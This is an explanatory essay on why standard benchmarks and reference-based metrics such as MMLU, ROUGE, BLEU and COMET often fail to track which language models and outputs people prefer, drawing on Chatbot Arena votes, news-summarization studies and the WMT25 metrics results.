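# Why standard benchmarks and metrics miss what people prefer in large language models

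## The claim and the terms it uses

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and writes replies to people's requests. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many companies have offered such models to the public as general assistants, and people who build, buy or study them need a way to compare them. They usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and a model's score is the share it gets right. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued that such benchmarks fail to show which models people would rather use. Users strongly prefer chat-trained models to the base models they are built from, they wrote, yet MMLU and similar tests "cannot effectively tell the difference"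 between them.

Their illustration starts from an MMLU question: what happens to the money supply if the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys bonds in the secondary market? They put it to LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta, and to Vicuna-13B, which they had made themselves by training LLaMA further on conversations. Both replies amount to the right answer, that the money supply grows. Then comes a follow-up that no multiple-choice test includes: how does this affect my daily life, with three examples? LLaMA's three examples are one phrase about increasing the money supply, repeated with small additions. Vicuna's are short paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment. (Vicuna's reply has a mistake in it. It has mortgage rates going up when the central bank buys bonds, and such purchases normally push rates down. GPT-4, the model that the researchers used to grade the pair, passed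 the reply as accurate anyway.)

### Tests, metrics and training

A fixed-answer test is a benchmark whose answers a program can check. In MMLU, the answer is a letter. In HumanEval, the model writes a small Python function, and a program runs it against unit tests. An open-ended task has many acceptable answers. For example, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes a sample request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home, and nobody could write an answer key for that request.

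Researchers working on summaries and translations faced this difficulty long before chat assistants existed. They mostly dealt with it by using automatic metrics, which are formulas or programs that score an output without a person reading it. The common ones compare the output with a reference, a text (usually written by a person) that is used as the correct output. If the reference summary of a news story is "The council approved the budget on Monday", ROUGE, a metric for summaries, counts how many of those words and word sequences appear in the model's summary.

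A base model has learned only to continue text. Type "Write a letter to my landlord about the broken heating" into one and the continuation may well be a second writing exercise of the same sort, because on many web pages that is what follows such a line. Preference training is further training that makes a model produce the outputs people choose. Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, used it to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps:

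1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer.
3. The model from the first step answered 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it towards answers to which the reward model gave high marks.

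Vicuna went through only something like the first step, learning to imitate conversations that users had shared. Zheng and colleagues use "aligned models" to cover both kinds of training. This limits what their example can prove, because reinforcement learning on human rankings might affect scores and preferences differently than imitation does.

### Votes and ratings

In this literature, a human preference is a person's choice between two or more outputs for the same request. The largest public source of such choices is the website Chatbot Arena. The research organisation LMSYS opened it in April 2023, and a company now called Arena has since taken it over. Arena reports a total of more than 82 million votes.

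In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe a voting system in which a visitor types any prompt and two models, labelled A and B, answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation for as many turns as they need to decide, then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are visible don't count towards the rankings. Chiang and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of scores because they saw no practical way to get a crowd of strangers to grade by the same standard.

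Later evidence suggests they chose well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed from May 2023 to August 2024. People became harder to please over that period. The share of "both are bad" verdicts rose in all fourteen pairs that drew many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. But people did not change their minds about which model was better, since the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, when most of the voting took place.

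The simplest summary of votes is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which people choose a model's output over a rival's. For example, Ouyang and colleagues' contractors chose the largest InstructGPT over GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When there are more than two models, a win rate depends on which rivals a model is compared with, so a middling model compared mostly with poor ones will look strong.

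Chess players solved this problem decades ago with the Elo rating, and Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, borrowed it for their first leaderboard. Each model gets a number R, its arena score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If one model is rated 1300 and another 1200, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is 0.562, and 1/1.562 is 0.64, so the stronger model should win about 64% of the votes. A 200-point lead gives 76%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%, or odds of ten to one. On that first leaderboard, Vicuna-13B was rated 237 points above LLaMA-13B, so by the formula it should win about four in five votes.

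The 400 comes from chess. According to notes for the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), the US Chess Federation already treated 200 points as the width of a class of players, and Elo wanted a lead of one class to mean a win probability of about 75%. The starting level is also arbitrary, since only the gaps between ratings are meaningful. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call multiplying the fitted numbers by 400 and adding 1000 "purely cosmetic".

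Elo's own procedure adjusts two ratings a little after every game. Arena has since moved to the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same curve but fits all the ratings at once by finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. With only two models, the gap between their scores restates the win rate. If A beats B in 64 votes out of 100, the odds are 64 to 36, the base-10 logarithm of those odds is 0.25, and multiplying by 400 gives a gap of 100 points. With three or more models, the method can also predict results for pairs that have never been compared. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, Bradley-Terry predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time. This relies on the strong assumption that every model can be placed on a single scale of strength for all voters and all requests.

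An arena score is purely relative, so a high score does not show that the model's answers were good. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, for example, count a tie as half a win for each side when they fit ratings to Arena data, and leave out the "both are bad" votes. Calculating what people prefer from their votes also involves some statistical judgement. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024) added answer length and three kinds of formatting (headers, bold type and lists) to the calculation, so that a model's score would reflect its strength with those features held constant. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records further corrections from May 2026, for votes that Arena gathers by turning ordinary chats into comparisons. One offsets an advantage for the answer on the left, and another offsets an advantage for models from the company whose model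 wrote the earlier part of the chat.

### The argument and its premises

Spelled out, the case that standard scores miss all this runs as follows.

1. People use these models mostly for open-ended tasks.
2. Metrics that compare outputs with references misjudge good outputs that differ from the reference.
3. Fixed-answer tests cover a small part of what people use the models for.
4. Training can change which model people prefer without changing its scores, and can change its scores without changing what people prefer.

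Therefore scores on these measures track human preference poorly.

Much of this claim comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who in 2022 sorted the prompts that OpenAI's customers were sending. They found that most called for open-ended writing, and concluded that the public datasets of the time were "not reflective" of how people used the models. They also found that preference training lowered GPT-3's scores on several public tests, even though their contractors liked the outputs much better. Zheng and colleagues stated that most questions people ask chatbots have no reference answer, and that ROUGE and similar metrics are ineffective for them.

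Chiang and colleagues also complain that test questions leak into training data, which means a model may have seen the answers. Leakage inflates a score whatever the test is supposed to measure, so the argument above does not depend on whether it happens.

Premises 1 to 3 don't establish the conclusion by themselves. A reader can grant that people mostly want open-ended help, and that fixed-answer tests contain almost none of it, and still reject the conclusion. A spelling test covers very little of a secretary's job, but it might still identify the better secretary if people who spell well tend to do the rest of the job well too. Similarly, whatever raises a model's MMLU score (more data, a bigger network) may also improve its letters and its advice, in which case the test would predict preferences for tasks it doesn't include.

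The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4, which as it stands is only a claim that something is possible. One pair of models whose scores and votes disagree is enough to establish it. How much we can conclude from it depends on how common such pairs are. The usual example compares a base model with its own chat-trained version, but hardly any user faces that choice, since users choose between finished assistants.

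The conclusion also uses "scores" loosely, to cover both the output of a metric such as ROUGE and the result of a test such as MMLU. Premise 2 concerns only the metrics. Even if word overlap is a very poor guide to preference, test results could still be a decent one.

### Three readings of the conclusion

Zheng and colleagues' wording leaves unclear how strongly to read "poorly." They write that stronger user preference "does not always correspond" to better benchmark scores, which is a modest claim. Shortly afterwards they make a stronger one, that there is a "fundamental discrepancy" between what users find useful and what the benchmarks reward. The conclusion can mean at least three things, and each has to be checked against the evidence separately, because a finding that refutes one may not refute the others.

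One reading of the claim is that benchmark scores carry no information about which models people prefer. If so, knowing that one model beats another by twenty points on MMLU would not help someone predict which will win a vote any better than chance. A clear correlation between scores and votes across a broad range of models would refute this reading. Zheng and colleagues do not go this far, since they recommend using both standard and preference-based benchmarks.

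**Scores rank some kinds of model wrongly.** In this version of the claim, scores may follow votes well enough in general but still misrank a recognisable class of models, most likely base models. A high overall correlation does not refute this, because a few misplaced models barely change a correlation over a hundred models. Testing it requires checking whether the errors keep affecting the same kind of model, and whether anyone has to choose between models of that kind and the rest.

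**Scores cannot separate models of similar strength.** A test might distinguish weak models from strong ones but fail to separate the top dozen. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) argues roughly this. It says that a good benchmark should both reliably separate models and reflect real preferences, and that static or closed-ended tests such as MMLU do not meet this standard. This reading of the claim probably matters most to someone choosing among the best models.

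Votes can't always separate closely matched models either, so the claim needs a fair standard of comparison. Moondra and colleagues report that in May 2026 the top fifty models on Arena's site were within 50 points of one another. By the rating formula, the leader would then win about 57% of its votes against the fiftieth model (they give the figure as 53%). Arena now lists a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, which gives the best and worst ranks it could hold given the uncertainty in all the models' scores. When the votes for two models are too close to rank them, a test that also fails to rank them hasn't missed any difference in preference that can be shown to exist.

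## Scoring a text by its similarity to a reference

Premise 2 is that metrics built on references misjudge good outputs that differ from the reference. It is the easiest of the four premises to test because the metrics are short formulas that anyone can work through by hand. BLEU and ROUGE count the words that a text shares with the reference. BERTScore compares the two using vectors, lists of numbers that represent each word's meaning in its sentence. All three rest on the assumption that a text resembling what a competent person wrote is probably good.

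### How the formulas work

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004. Its basic version, ROUGE-N, works with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

ROUGE-N = (n-grams that the output and the reference share) / (n-grams in the reference)

ROUGE-1 measures recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the output. ROUGE-2 does the same for adjacent word pairs. An n-gram that occurs twice in the reference counts twice only if it also occurs at least twice in the output. A system could get perfect recall by writing until it had used every likely word, so researchers often combine recall (R) with precision (P), which is the number of matching n-grams divided by the number of n-grams in the output. They usually combine the two as F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

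ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference has m words and the output has n, then

R = LCS / m, P = LCS / n, and ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

Kishore Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for translation in 2002. It starts from precision. Let p1 to p4 be the precision for single words and for runs of two, three and four words. Then

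BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

BP is a brevity penalty, which stops a system from scoring well by producing only a few words that are likely to match the reference. It equals 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) when the output's length c is less than the reference's length r.

Suppose the reference summary of a news story is "the court dismissed the lawsuit on thursday". One system writes "the court dismissed the appeal on thursday", which is false, and another writes "a judge threw out the case", which is true.

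| Metric | False summary | True summary |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 recall | 6/7 = 0.86 | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| ROUGE-2 recall | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| BLEU | 0.49 | 0 |

The false summary differs from the reference in only one word. That word makes the summary false, but the formulas give it the same weight as any other. The true summary gets credit only for matching the word "the".

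BERTScore uses BERT, a neural network from Google that turns each word into a vector which depends on the words around it. Write x for the vectors of the m reference words and y for those of the output. Each reference word is paired with the most similar output word, and recall is the average similarity:

R = (1/m) × Σ_i max_j cos(x_i, y_j)

Precision does the same starting from the output, and F1 combines the two as before. This raises the true summary's score, since "judge" can earn partial credit for "court", and "case" for "lawsuit". It does much less to lower the false summary's score, because "appeal" and "lawsuit" occur in the same kinds of sentence, and a network that learned its vectors from usage will tend to give them similar ones.

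Researchers don't rely on these metrics to judge a single sentence. They average the scores over hundreds of texts, which should cancel out accidents of wording as long as these affect every system about equally. There was some evidence for this in summarization. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) reports that earlier studies had found small ROUGE differences unreliable, but that researchers took a gap of five points or more (on a scale of 0 to 100) as a sign that people would prefer the higher-scoring system. Averaging does not help, though, if one system consistently words things differently from the references.

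### GPT-3 and the news

GPT-3 turned out to be such a system. Goyal and colleagues compared it with BRIO and T0. BRIO was then the best system on the two standard collections of news summaries, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Its makers had fine-tuned a separate version for each collection by training it further on that collection's articles and reference summaries. T0 had been trained on a mixture of tasks that included both collections. The version of GPT-3 was text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's instruction-trained models. As far as the researchers knew, OpenAI had not trained it on either collection. They gave it only a one-line request to summarize each article, in three sentences for CNN articles and one for BBC articles.

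The old test articles might have been in GPT-3's training data, so the researchers collected 100 new ones from CNN and 100 from the BBC, all from March to June 2022. For each set they recruited 60 people online, Americans for CNN and British residents for the BBC. Each participant read five articles and picked the best and worst of the three summaries of each, with ties allowed, so three people judged the summaries of each article. The researchers deliberately didn't define a good summary and asked people to go by what they would like to see when browsing the web.

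The researchers even helped BRIO by finding its junk summaries by hand and replacing them with better attempts where they could. BRIO had never trained on complete articles, because the makers of XSum had cut the first sentence from each BBC article and used it as the summary of the rest. When given complete articles, BRIO produced junk, such as a photo caption, for around 30% of them.

The votes below are the percentage of articles on which a majority chose the system as best. The ROUGE-L scores come from 500 articles in each collection's test set.

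| System | Best, CNN | Best, BBC | ROUGE-L, CNN | ROUGE-L, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 57% | 24.7 | 20.6 |
| BRIO | 36% | 20% | 31.4 | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 30% | 28.5 | 35.8 |

People preferred GPT-3 by more than 20 percentage points on both CNN and XSum, but it had the lowest ROUGE-L score on both. It scored about 7 points below BRIO on CNN and 20 points below on XSum, and researchers had trusted gaps of five points. On CNN, GPT-3 scored lower than earlier papers had reported for copying an article's first three sentences. BRIO also scored higher than GPT-3 on BLEU and BERTScore in both sets.

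The three readers of an article often disagreed. All three chose GPT-3 as best for fewer than 30% of articles, and at least one chose the runner-up for more than 60%. Readers therefore preferred GPT-3 only on average, but the averages are far enough apart that chance is a poor explanation.

T0 had higher ROUGE scores than GPT-3 on three of the four test collections. The exception was Newsroom, the only one T0 had not trained on. T0's advantage therefore looks much more like familiarity with the style of the references than skill at summarizing. This is evidence that similarity scores can misrank models that haven't trained on the references.

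One possible remedy is to drop the reference and compare the summary with the article itself. Goyal and colleagues tested seven metrics of this kind, two for general quality and five for factual accuracy. None reproduced the human ranking on both collections. On CNN, six of the seven did not rank GPT-3 first among the three systems, and most of the accuracy metrics ranked it last, although the researchers had rarely found factual errors when they read its summaries.

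The metrics did better on XSum's BBC articles, where six of the seven ranked the systems in the same order as people did: GPT-3, then T0, then BRIO. But the researchers noticed that these metrics tend to give lower scores to summaries with more new wording. GPT-3 reworded more than BRIO on CNN but copied more than BRIO on XSum, so the metrics may have agreed with people on XSum only because GPT-3 copied more there.

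Two of the accuracy metrics, FactCC and DAE, also depend indirectly on references, because their developers trained them on reference summaries as examples of correct text. Other metrics had been tested only on the mistakes of fine-tuned models when their designers chose the components.

The people in this experiment judged new articles and the metrics scored old ones, so GPT-3 might have been worse on the old ones. Jain, Keshava and colleagues (2023) largely addressed this for CNN in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning*. They took 100 of the same 500 test articles and had three people rate each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. GPT-3 averaged 4.80, BRIO 4.65 and T0 4.27. The ROUGE-L scores on these articles were 22.1 for GPT-3, 28.2 for BRIO and 26.6 for T0. GPT-3's lead over BRIO is small, and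 people rated the summaries rather than choosing between them. The comparison with T0 is clearer, because people rated T0 half a point below GPT-3 although its ROUGE-L score was 4.5 points higher. Nobody in these studies ran the same check on XSum.

### Were the references at fault?

A defender of ROUGE can accept all of this and blame poor references rather than the metric itself. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) makes the best case for this view.

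Nobody wrote the references in either collection as model answers. CNN/DailyMail uses the bullet points that the two news sites printed beside their stories, which read badly when run together. In one example, about an expensive handbag, the brand's name appears only in the last sentence, with nothing to connect it to the rest. XSum has a worse problem because it removes each article's opening sentence and uses it as the reference. That sentence often contains facts that the rest of the article never repeats, so the reference makes claims that the remaining text doesn't support.

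The researchers took 100 articles from each collection and compared the reference summaries with those from 18 model set-ups, covering ten language models and two fine-tuned systems, BRIO and Pegasus. Three crowd workers rated each summary, marking faithfulness (whether the article supports the summary) as yes or no and scoring coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. Most systems scored higher than the references on all three measures.

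The researchers then used Kendall's τ to compare how whole systems ranked by ROUGE-L and by the ratings. Kendall's τ is the share of system pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would give.

| Quality rated | References | Largest InstructGPT | τ with ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail: faithfulness | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
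| CNN/DailyMail: coherence | 3.20 | 4.15 | 0.48 |
| CNN/DailyMail: relevance | 3.94 | 4.60 | 0.72 |
| XSum: faithfulness | 0.37 | 0.97 | −0.27 |
| XSum: coherence | 4.13 | 4.41 | 0.71 |
| XSum: relevance | 3.00 | 4.28 | 0.30 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.72 means that ROUGE-L and the raters agreed on 86% of pairs. At −0.27 they agreed on about 37%, so in a pair of XSum systems, the one with the lower score was more often the more faithful. ROUGE-L did best on qualities that the references had. The XSum references are coherent but mostly unfaithful, and ROUGE-L correlated positively with the ratings for coherence and negatively with those for faithfulness. BERTScore's figures are almost the same as ROUGE-L's, which suggests that a subtler measure of similarity doesn't help when the reference is wrong.

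To test the explanation directly, Zhang and colleagues paid six freelance writers $4 an article for new summaries of 50 articles from each collection. When they recomputed ROUGE-L on XSum against the new summaries, its correlation with faithfulness went from negative to clearly positive. They plot this change without giving a coefficient, and they checked only faithfulness, and only on XSum. The result is still good evidence that bad references caused much of the failure on XSum.

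Poor references don't explain the results on CNN/DailyMail. The references there were better and τ with relevance reached 0.72, yet Zhang and colleagues found that ROUGE-L still ranked the fine-tuned systems too high relative to the language models. The correlation could be high despite this error because only two of the 18 set-ups were fine-tuned systems. When they compared language models only with one another, a ROUGE-L gap of more than five points usually went with better ratings. In 2023, ROUGE-L could therefore have been somewhat useful for choosing between two similar language models, but it would have misled someone choosing between BRIO and GPT-3.

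### When the model writes as well as the reference author

Better references can improve a similarity metric only to a limited extent. The score is highest when the output copies the reference word for word, so a summary better than the reference must still score below a copy of it. While systems write worse than the reference's author, an output closer to the reference is usually better. Once a system writes as well as the author, the two texts differ mostly in style and choice of content, and the system still loses points for those differences.

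Zhang and colleagues showed six people 100 pairs of summaries, one by a freelancer and one by the largest InstructGPT, with average lengths of 53 and 52 words. Overall, the six liked the two equally, though the styles were quite different. The model copied from the article in runs of 12 words on average, compared with two for the freelancers. A metric that used a freelancer's summary as the reference would have penalized the model for its copying, although readers as a group didn't mind it.

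Each of the six readers had consistent preferences, but the readers disagreed with one another. Their agreement on which summary was better overall was 0.07 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed moderately on the narrower question of which summary contained more facts, at 0.32. One reader had also written summaries for the project and, like the other writers, paraphrased heavily, yet chose the summaries the model had assembled from copied text 57% of the time. If people don't prefer the style they write in, a summary's similarity to one person's writing is a weak guide to what that person would choose, let alone anyone else.

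People also want different summaries of the same article. Goyal and colleagues asked GPT-3 for summaries that focused on one name from the story, and crowd workers preferred them 70% of the time over summaries from a system built for such requests. A general-purpose reference would have been of little use for scoring either system's summaries.

A strong model could write the references if paid writers are no longer good enough. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, using existing human ratings, including those of Zhang and colleagues. On XSum, references from Qwen1.5-72B raised ROUGE-L's τ with relevance ratings from 0.26 to 0.71, and references from Llama 2 70B raised it to 0.63. But its τ with coherence ratings fell from 0.68 to 0.50 with Qwen's references and to 0.37 with Llama's.

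The systems in these collections were older than the two models that wrote the references, so a similarity score ought to work here. Such a score suits Xu and colleagues' purpose of grading models small enough to run on a phone, but it doesn't help anyone grade the best model available, because no better model exists to write the reference.

### Evidence from newer models

All the systems in those ratings are now obsolete, and the GPT-3 results are best read as history. Later work has mostly found the same weakness, in a more severe form. The fullest check on summaries is by Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *References Matter*. They began by asking how well people score against one another. In three collections with several human summaries per document, they scored each human summary with ROUGE-L against the others. The averages were 28.5, 27.5 and 24.9 out of 100. GPT-3's score of 24.7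 on CNN, which had looked like a failure, is only a little below what one competent person gets when measured against others. (The comparison is rough, since the documents and the references differ.)

The choice of reference also affects which system wins. Casola and colleagues drew references at random, ranked the systems by each metric, repeated this 100 times and compared the rankings. With one reference per document, which is all that most collections have, rankings by ROUGE or BLEU agreed only weakly or moderately from one draw to another, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated. In one collection, which had very short summaries, all the metrics were stable. In the largest comparison, with 20 systems, a common form of ROUGE needed five to ten references to be as stable as BERTScore was with one. If a researcher reports that model A beats model B by ROUGE on a single set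 of references, the result may therefore be due to who wrote those references.

To compare the scores with human judgment, Casola and colleagues had three master's students in computational linguistics rate summaries of 48 documents from 12 genres, including summaries by four language models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. They then measured item-level correlation, which is the extent to which individual summaries that people rate higher also get higher scores. The correlation was weak or absent, and it was lower for the language models than for systems from 2017 to 2019. Adding more references had improved the correlation for the older systems, but for the language models it made no difference or lowered it slightly. The students typically rated the models' summaries above the human ones. They picked Claude's as the best of the nine summaries for 17% of documents, compared with 9% for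 the average human summary.

That correlation is weak partly because the models' average ratings all lay between 4.07 and 4.82 out of 5, and any measure correlates poorly with ratings that hardly vary. The study does show that ROUGE scores are little help in predicting which of two good summaries people will rate higher. It doesn't prove that ROUGE is useless for ranking current models, because four models are too few to test whether it ranks whole systems correctly, and the researchers didn't try. ROUGE is still widely used. Casola and colleagues surveyed recent conference papers on summarization and found ROUGE in 79% and BERTScore in 44%.

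These metrics do little better on literary translation than on summarization, even though a translator has less freedom than a summarizer. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2026) reports a finding from Maharianto's 2026 systematic review of literary translation by large language models. Seven of the reviewed studies gave both overlap scores and the judgments of experts or readers, and the two broadly agreed in only one. This is a poor record for metrics meant to stand in for such judgments, although the count covers few studies and doesn't show how large the disagreements were.

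Zamaraeva and colleagues studied famous lines from Soviet film comedies. In one scene, a tsar's banquet table is piled with real caviar, but the rare foreign delicacy is a cheap canned vegetable spread whose Russian name means "eggplant caviar". English speakers would take "eggplant caviar" for a kind of caviar and miss the joke, so the approved translation uses "spread" instead. GPT-5.2, working without help, wrote "caviar", which loses the joke even though its line contains seven of the nine words in the approved version.

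Another line is a rhymed boast by a man playing the wolf in a children's show. The approved translation doesn't rhyme because the people who prepared it couldn't find a rhyme that worked. Without help, Claude Opus 5.5 gave a flat version that shares ten of the approved version's twelve words. Given an explanation of the line, it produced a rhyme ending "Oh, I know my stuff!" that shares only eight, though the researchers thought a professional translator would be glad to have it.

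In the same study, metrics trained on human ratings and used without references failed to track human judgment of these passages. A language model did track it when the researchers gave it the approved translation and an explanation of what made each line difficult. Some of this agreement may come from a shared standard, because the human judges had approved those translations and explanations. Still, a reference seems more useful to a grader that can consider its meaning than to a formula that measures a text's distance from it.

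## Metrics trained to predict human ratings

A learned metric is a neural network that is trained on a large set of human ratings and scores new texts by predicting how people would rate them. Machine translation is the natural place to test whether this training fixes the faults of ROUGE and BLEU, because a yearly contest called WMT has collected ratings of translations for almost two decades. Teams enter translation systems, bilingual raters score the output, and a companion contest measures how well different metrics agree with the raters.

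### How COMET and MetricX work

The ratings come in several forms. In direct assessment, a rater (often someone recruited online) gives each translation a single score. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark every error, and a formula usually takes off 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), a compromise between the two, raters mark errors as minor or major and then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves. *Remedy* (2025), which introduces a newer learned metric, treats MQM as the most reliable of these for good translations.

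COMET, one of the most widely used learned metrics, learns from such ratings in four steps:

1. An encoder reads the source text, the translation and the reference, and turns each into a vector: s, t and r. The encoder is XLM-RoBERTa, which Meta had already trained on text in 100 languages, so texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors even when their languages differ.
2. The metric compares the vectors entry by entry and joins the results into one long vector, x = [t, r, t⊙s, t⊙r, |t − s|, |t − r|], where ⊙ multiplies matching entries.
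3. A small network f turns x into a predicted rating, f(x).
4. Training adjusts the encoder and f to make the average of (f(x) − y)² as small as possible, where y is the human rating.

BERTScore also compares vectors, but it uses a fixed formula, whereas COMET can learn from human ratings which differences people mind. If raters regularly gave low scores to translations with one badly wrong noun, training would push COMET to score them low too, even if the rest of the sentence closely matched the reference.

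CometKiwi, a relative of COMET, predicts ratings without a reference, using an encoder that reads the source and the translation together. This avoids the expense of producing a reference and the errors a bad one can cause, but it leaves the metric less to check the translation against. Google's MetricX-25 comes in versions with and without a reference. Google started from Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters, and trained it first on direct assessments and then on a mixture of those and MQM scores. A label in the input specifies which kind of score to predict.

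All these networks learn from ratings of past systems. COMET-22, which many researchers use, learned mostly from the WMT contests of 2017 to 2019, before anyone entered a large language model. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, the organisers' report on the metrics of 2024, found that they mostly were not. In three language pairs, learned metrics still agreed well with professional translators, even on translations by language models.

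### The 2025 contest

The next year's results were much worse for learned metrics. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared scores from 48 automatic raters with human ratings. The raters included old formulas, learned metrics and general-purpose language models that the organisers prompted for a score. Each language pair had about 20 translation systems.

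They measured agreement in two ways. For whole systems, they calculated two p-values for the claim that the first system in each pair is better, one from the human ratings and one from the metric. Each pair scored 1 − |p_human − p_metric|, so a pair with p-values of 0.02 from the human ratings and 0.40 from the metric scored 0.62. For single segments, which were roughly paragraphs, they compared translations of the same segment and counted how often the metric and the rater agreed on which was better, or that the two were equal.

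The figures below are averages over the 14 language pairs with references. The middle column is the first recalculated without translation systems that might have been tuned on metrics.

| Automatic rater | Whole systems | Without tuned systems | Single segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted, no reference | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| TASER (OpenAI's o3), with reference | 0.846 | 0.840 | 0.549 |
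| Claude 4, prompted, no reference | 0.833 | 0.834 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 (vector similarity) | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.558 |
| chrF (overlap of character runs) | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25, with reference | 0.727 | 0.749 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25, no reference | 0.681 | 0.747 | 0.524 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.484 |

For comparison, the organisers included a control that used only the source text, not the translation. It scored 0.509 on whole systems and 0.193 on segments. CometKiwi was hardly better than the control at ranking systems.

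Prompted large language models were the best at ranking systems. On single paragraphs, the older similarity metrics scored highest, though they led COMET-22 by only about 0.02. The language models did much worse on this task, except for o3 with a reference, which scored nearly as well as the similarity metrics. The language models can still rank systems well because their mistakes on single paragraphs partly cancel out in a system's average.

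Lavie and colleagues were surprised that BLEU and chrF beat the learned metrics, and could only partly explain it. They had chosen unusually difficult texts, in longer segments and a wider range of languages than before, and learned metrics tend to do worse on material they weren't trained on. Using a simpler measure of agreement hardly changed the results. But when they removed the systems that might have been tuned on metrics, COMET-22's score rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while that of BLEU, which dates from 2002, barely moved. The two metrics were then only level, so tuning seems to account for COMET-22's whole deficit.

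### Translations unlike the training data

Translation into Egyptian Arabic gives the clearest example of an error that a metric was not trained to penalize. The contest asked for Egyptian Arabic, but many systems produced Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) estimates that about 60% of the translations had this fault. Raters gave these translations zero, as instructed.

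*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) is an automatic ranking that the organisers published before the human ratings were in. It usually combined five scores, three from learned metrics (MetricX-24, XCOMET and CometKiwi) and two from GEMBA, a prompt that asks a language model to rate a translation. For Egyptian Arabic, all three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small system built on Tencent's Hunyuan model, well above GPT-4.1. But the human ratings were 3.2 out of 100 for Shy-hunyuan-MT and 77.0 for GPT-4.1.

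CometKiwi had little chance of getting this right, because its input doesn't include which language the user asked for. The GEMBA prompt does include the language, and both of its judges scored GPT-4.1 higher, but by only 2 and 9 points. One of the judges was GPT-4.1 itself. Almaghout and colleagues found the same problem in four other language models, which gave high scores to accurate translations into standard Arabic despite being told to give zero for the wrong variety.

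Learned metrics do give some odd outputs low scores. Translation systems sometimes copy the source text instead of translating it, and the organisers checked whether CometKiwi would score such copies highly. The metric gave human references an average of 0.55, copies of the source 0.23, and texts that were half copy and half reference 0.38.

### Systems that aim at the metric

A team can also use a metric as a target. During training, reinforcement learning can reward a system for translations that the metric scores highly. Later, the system can write many candidate translations and keep the one the metric likes best. A common form of this is minimum Bayes risk decoding, which treats the system's own candidates y₁ to yₙ as references and picks the candidate h with the highest average score:

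(1/n) × Σ_i M(h, y_i)

Here M is a metric such as COMET. Eleven of the 36 teams in the 2025 translation contest reported using this method.

Picking the candidate with the top score favors candidates the metric overrates as well as better ones. Suppose a candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. A candidate that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better in quality, and the other point is error. This inflates the system's score relative to a rival that doesn't select its outputs this way.

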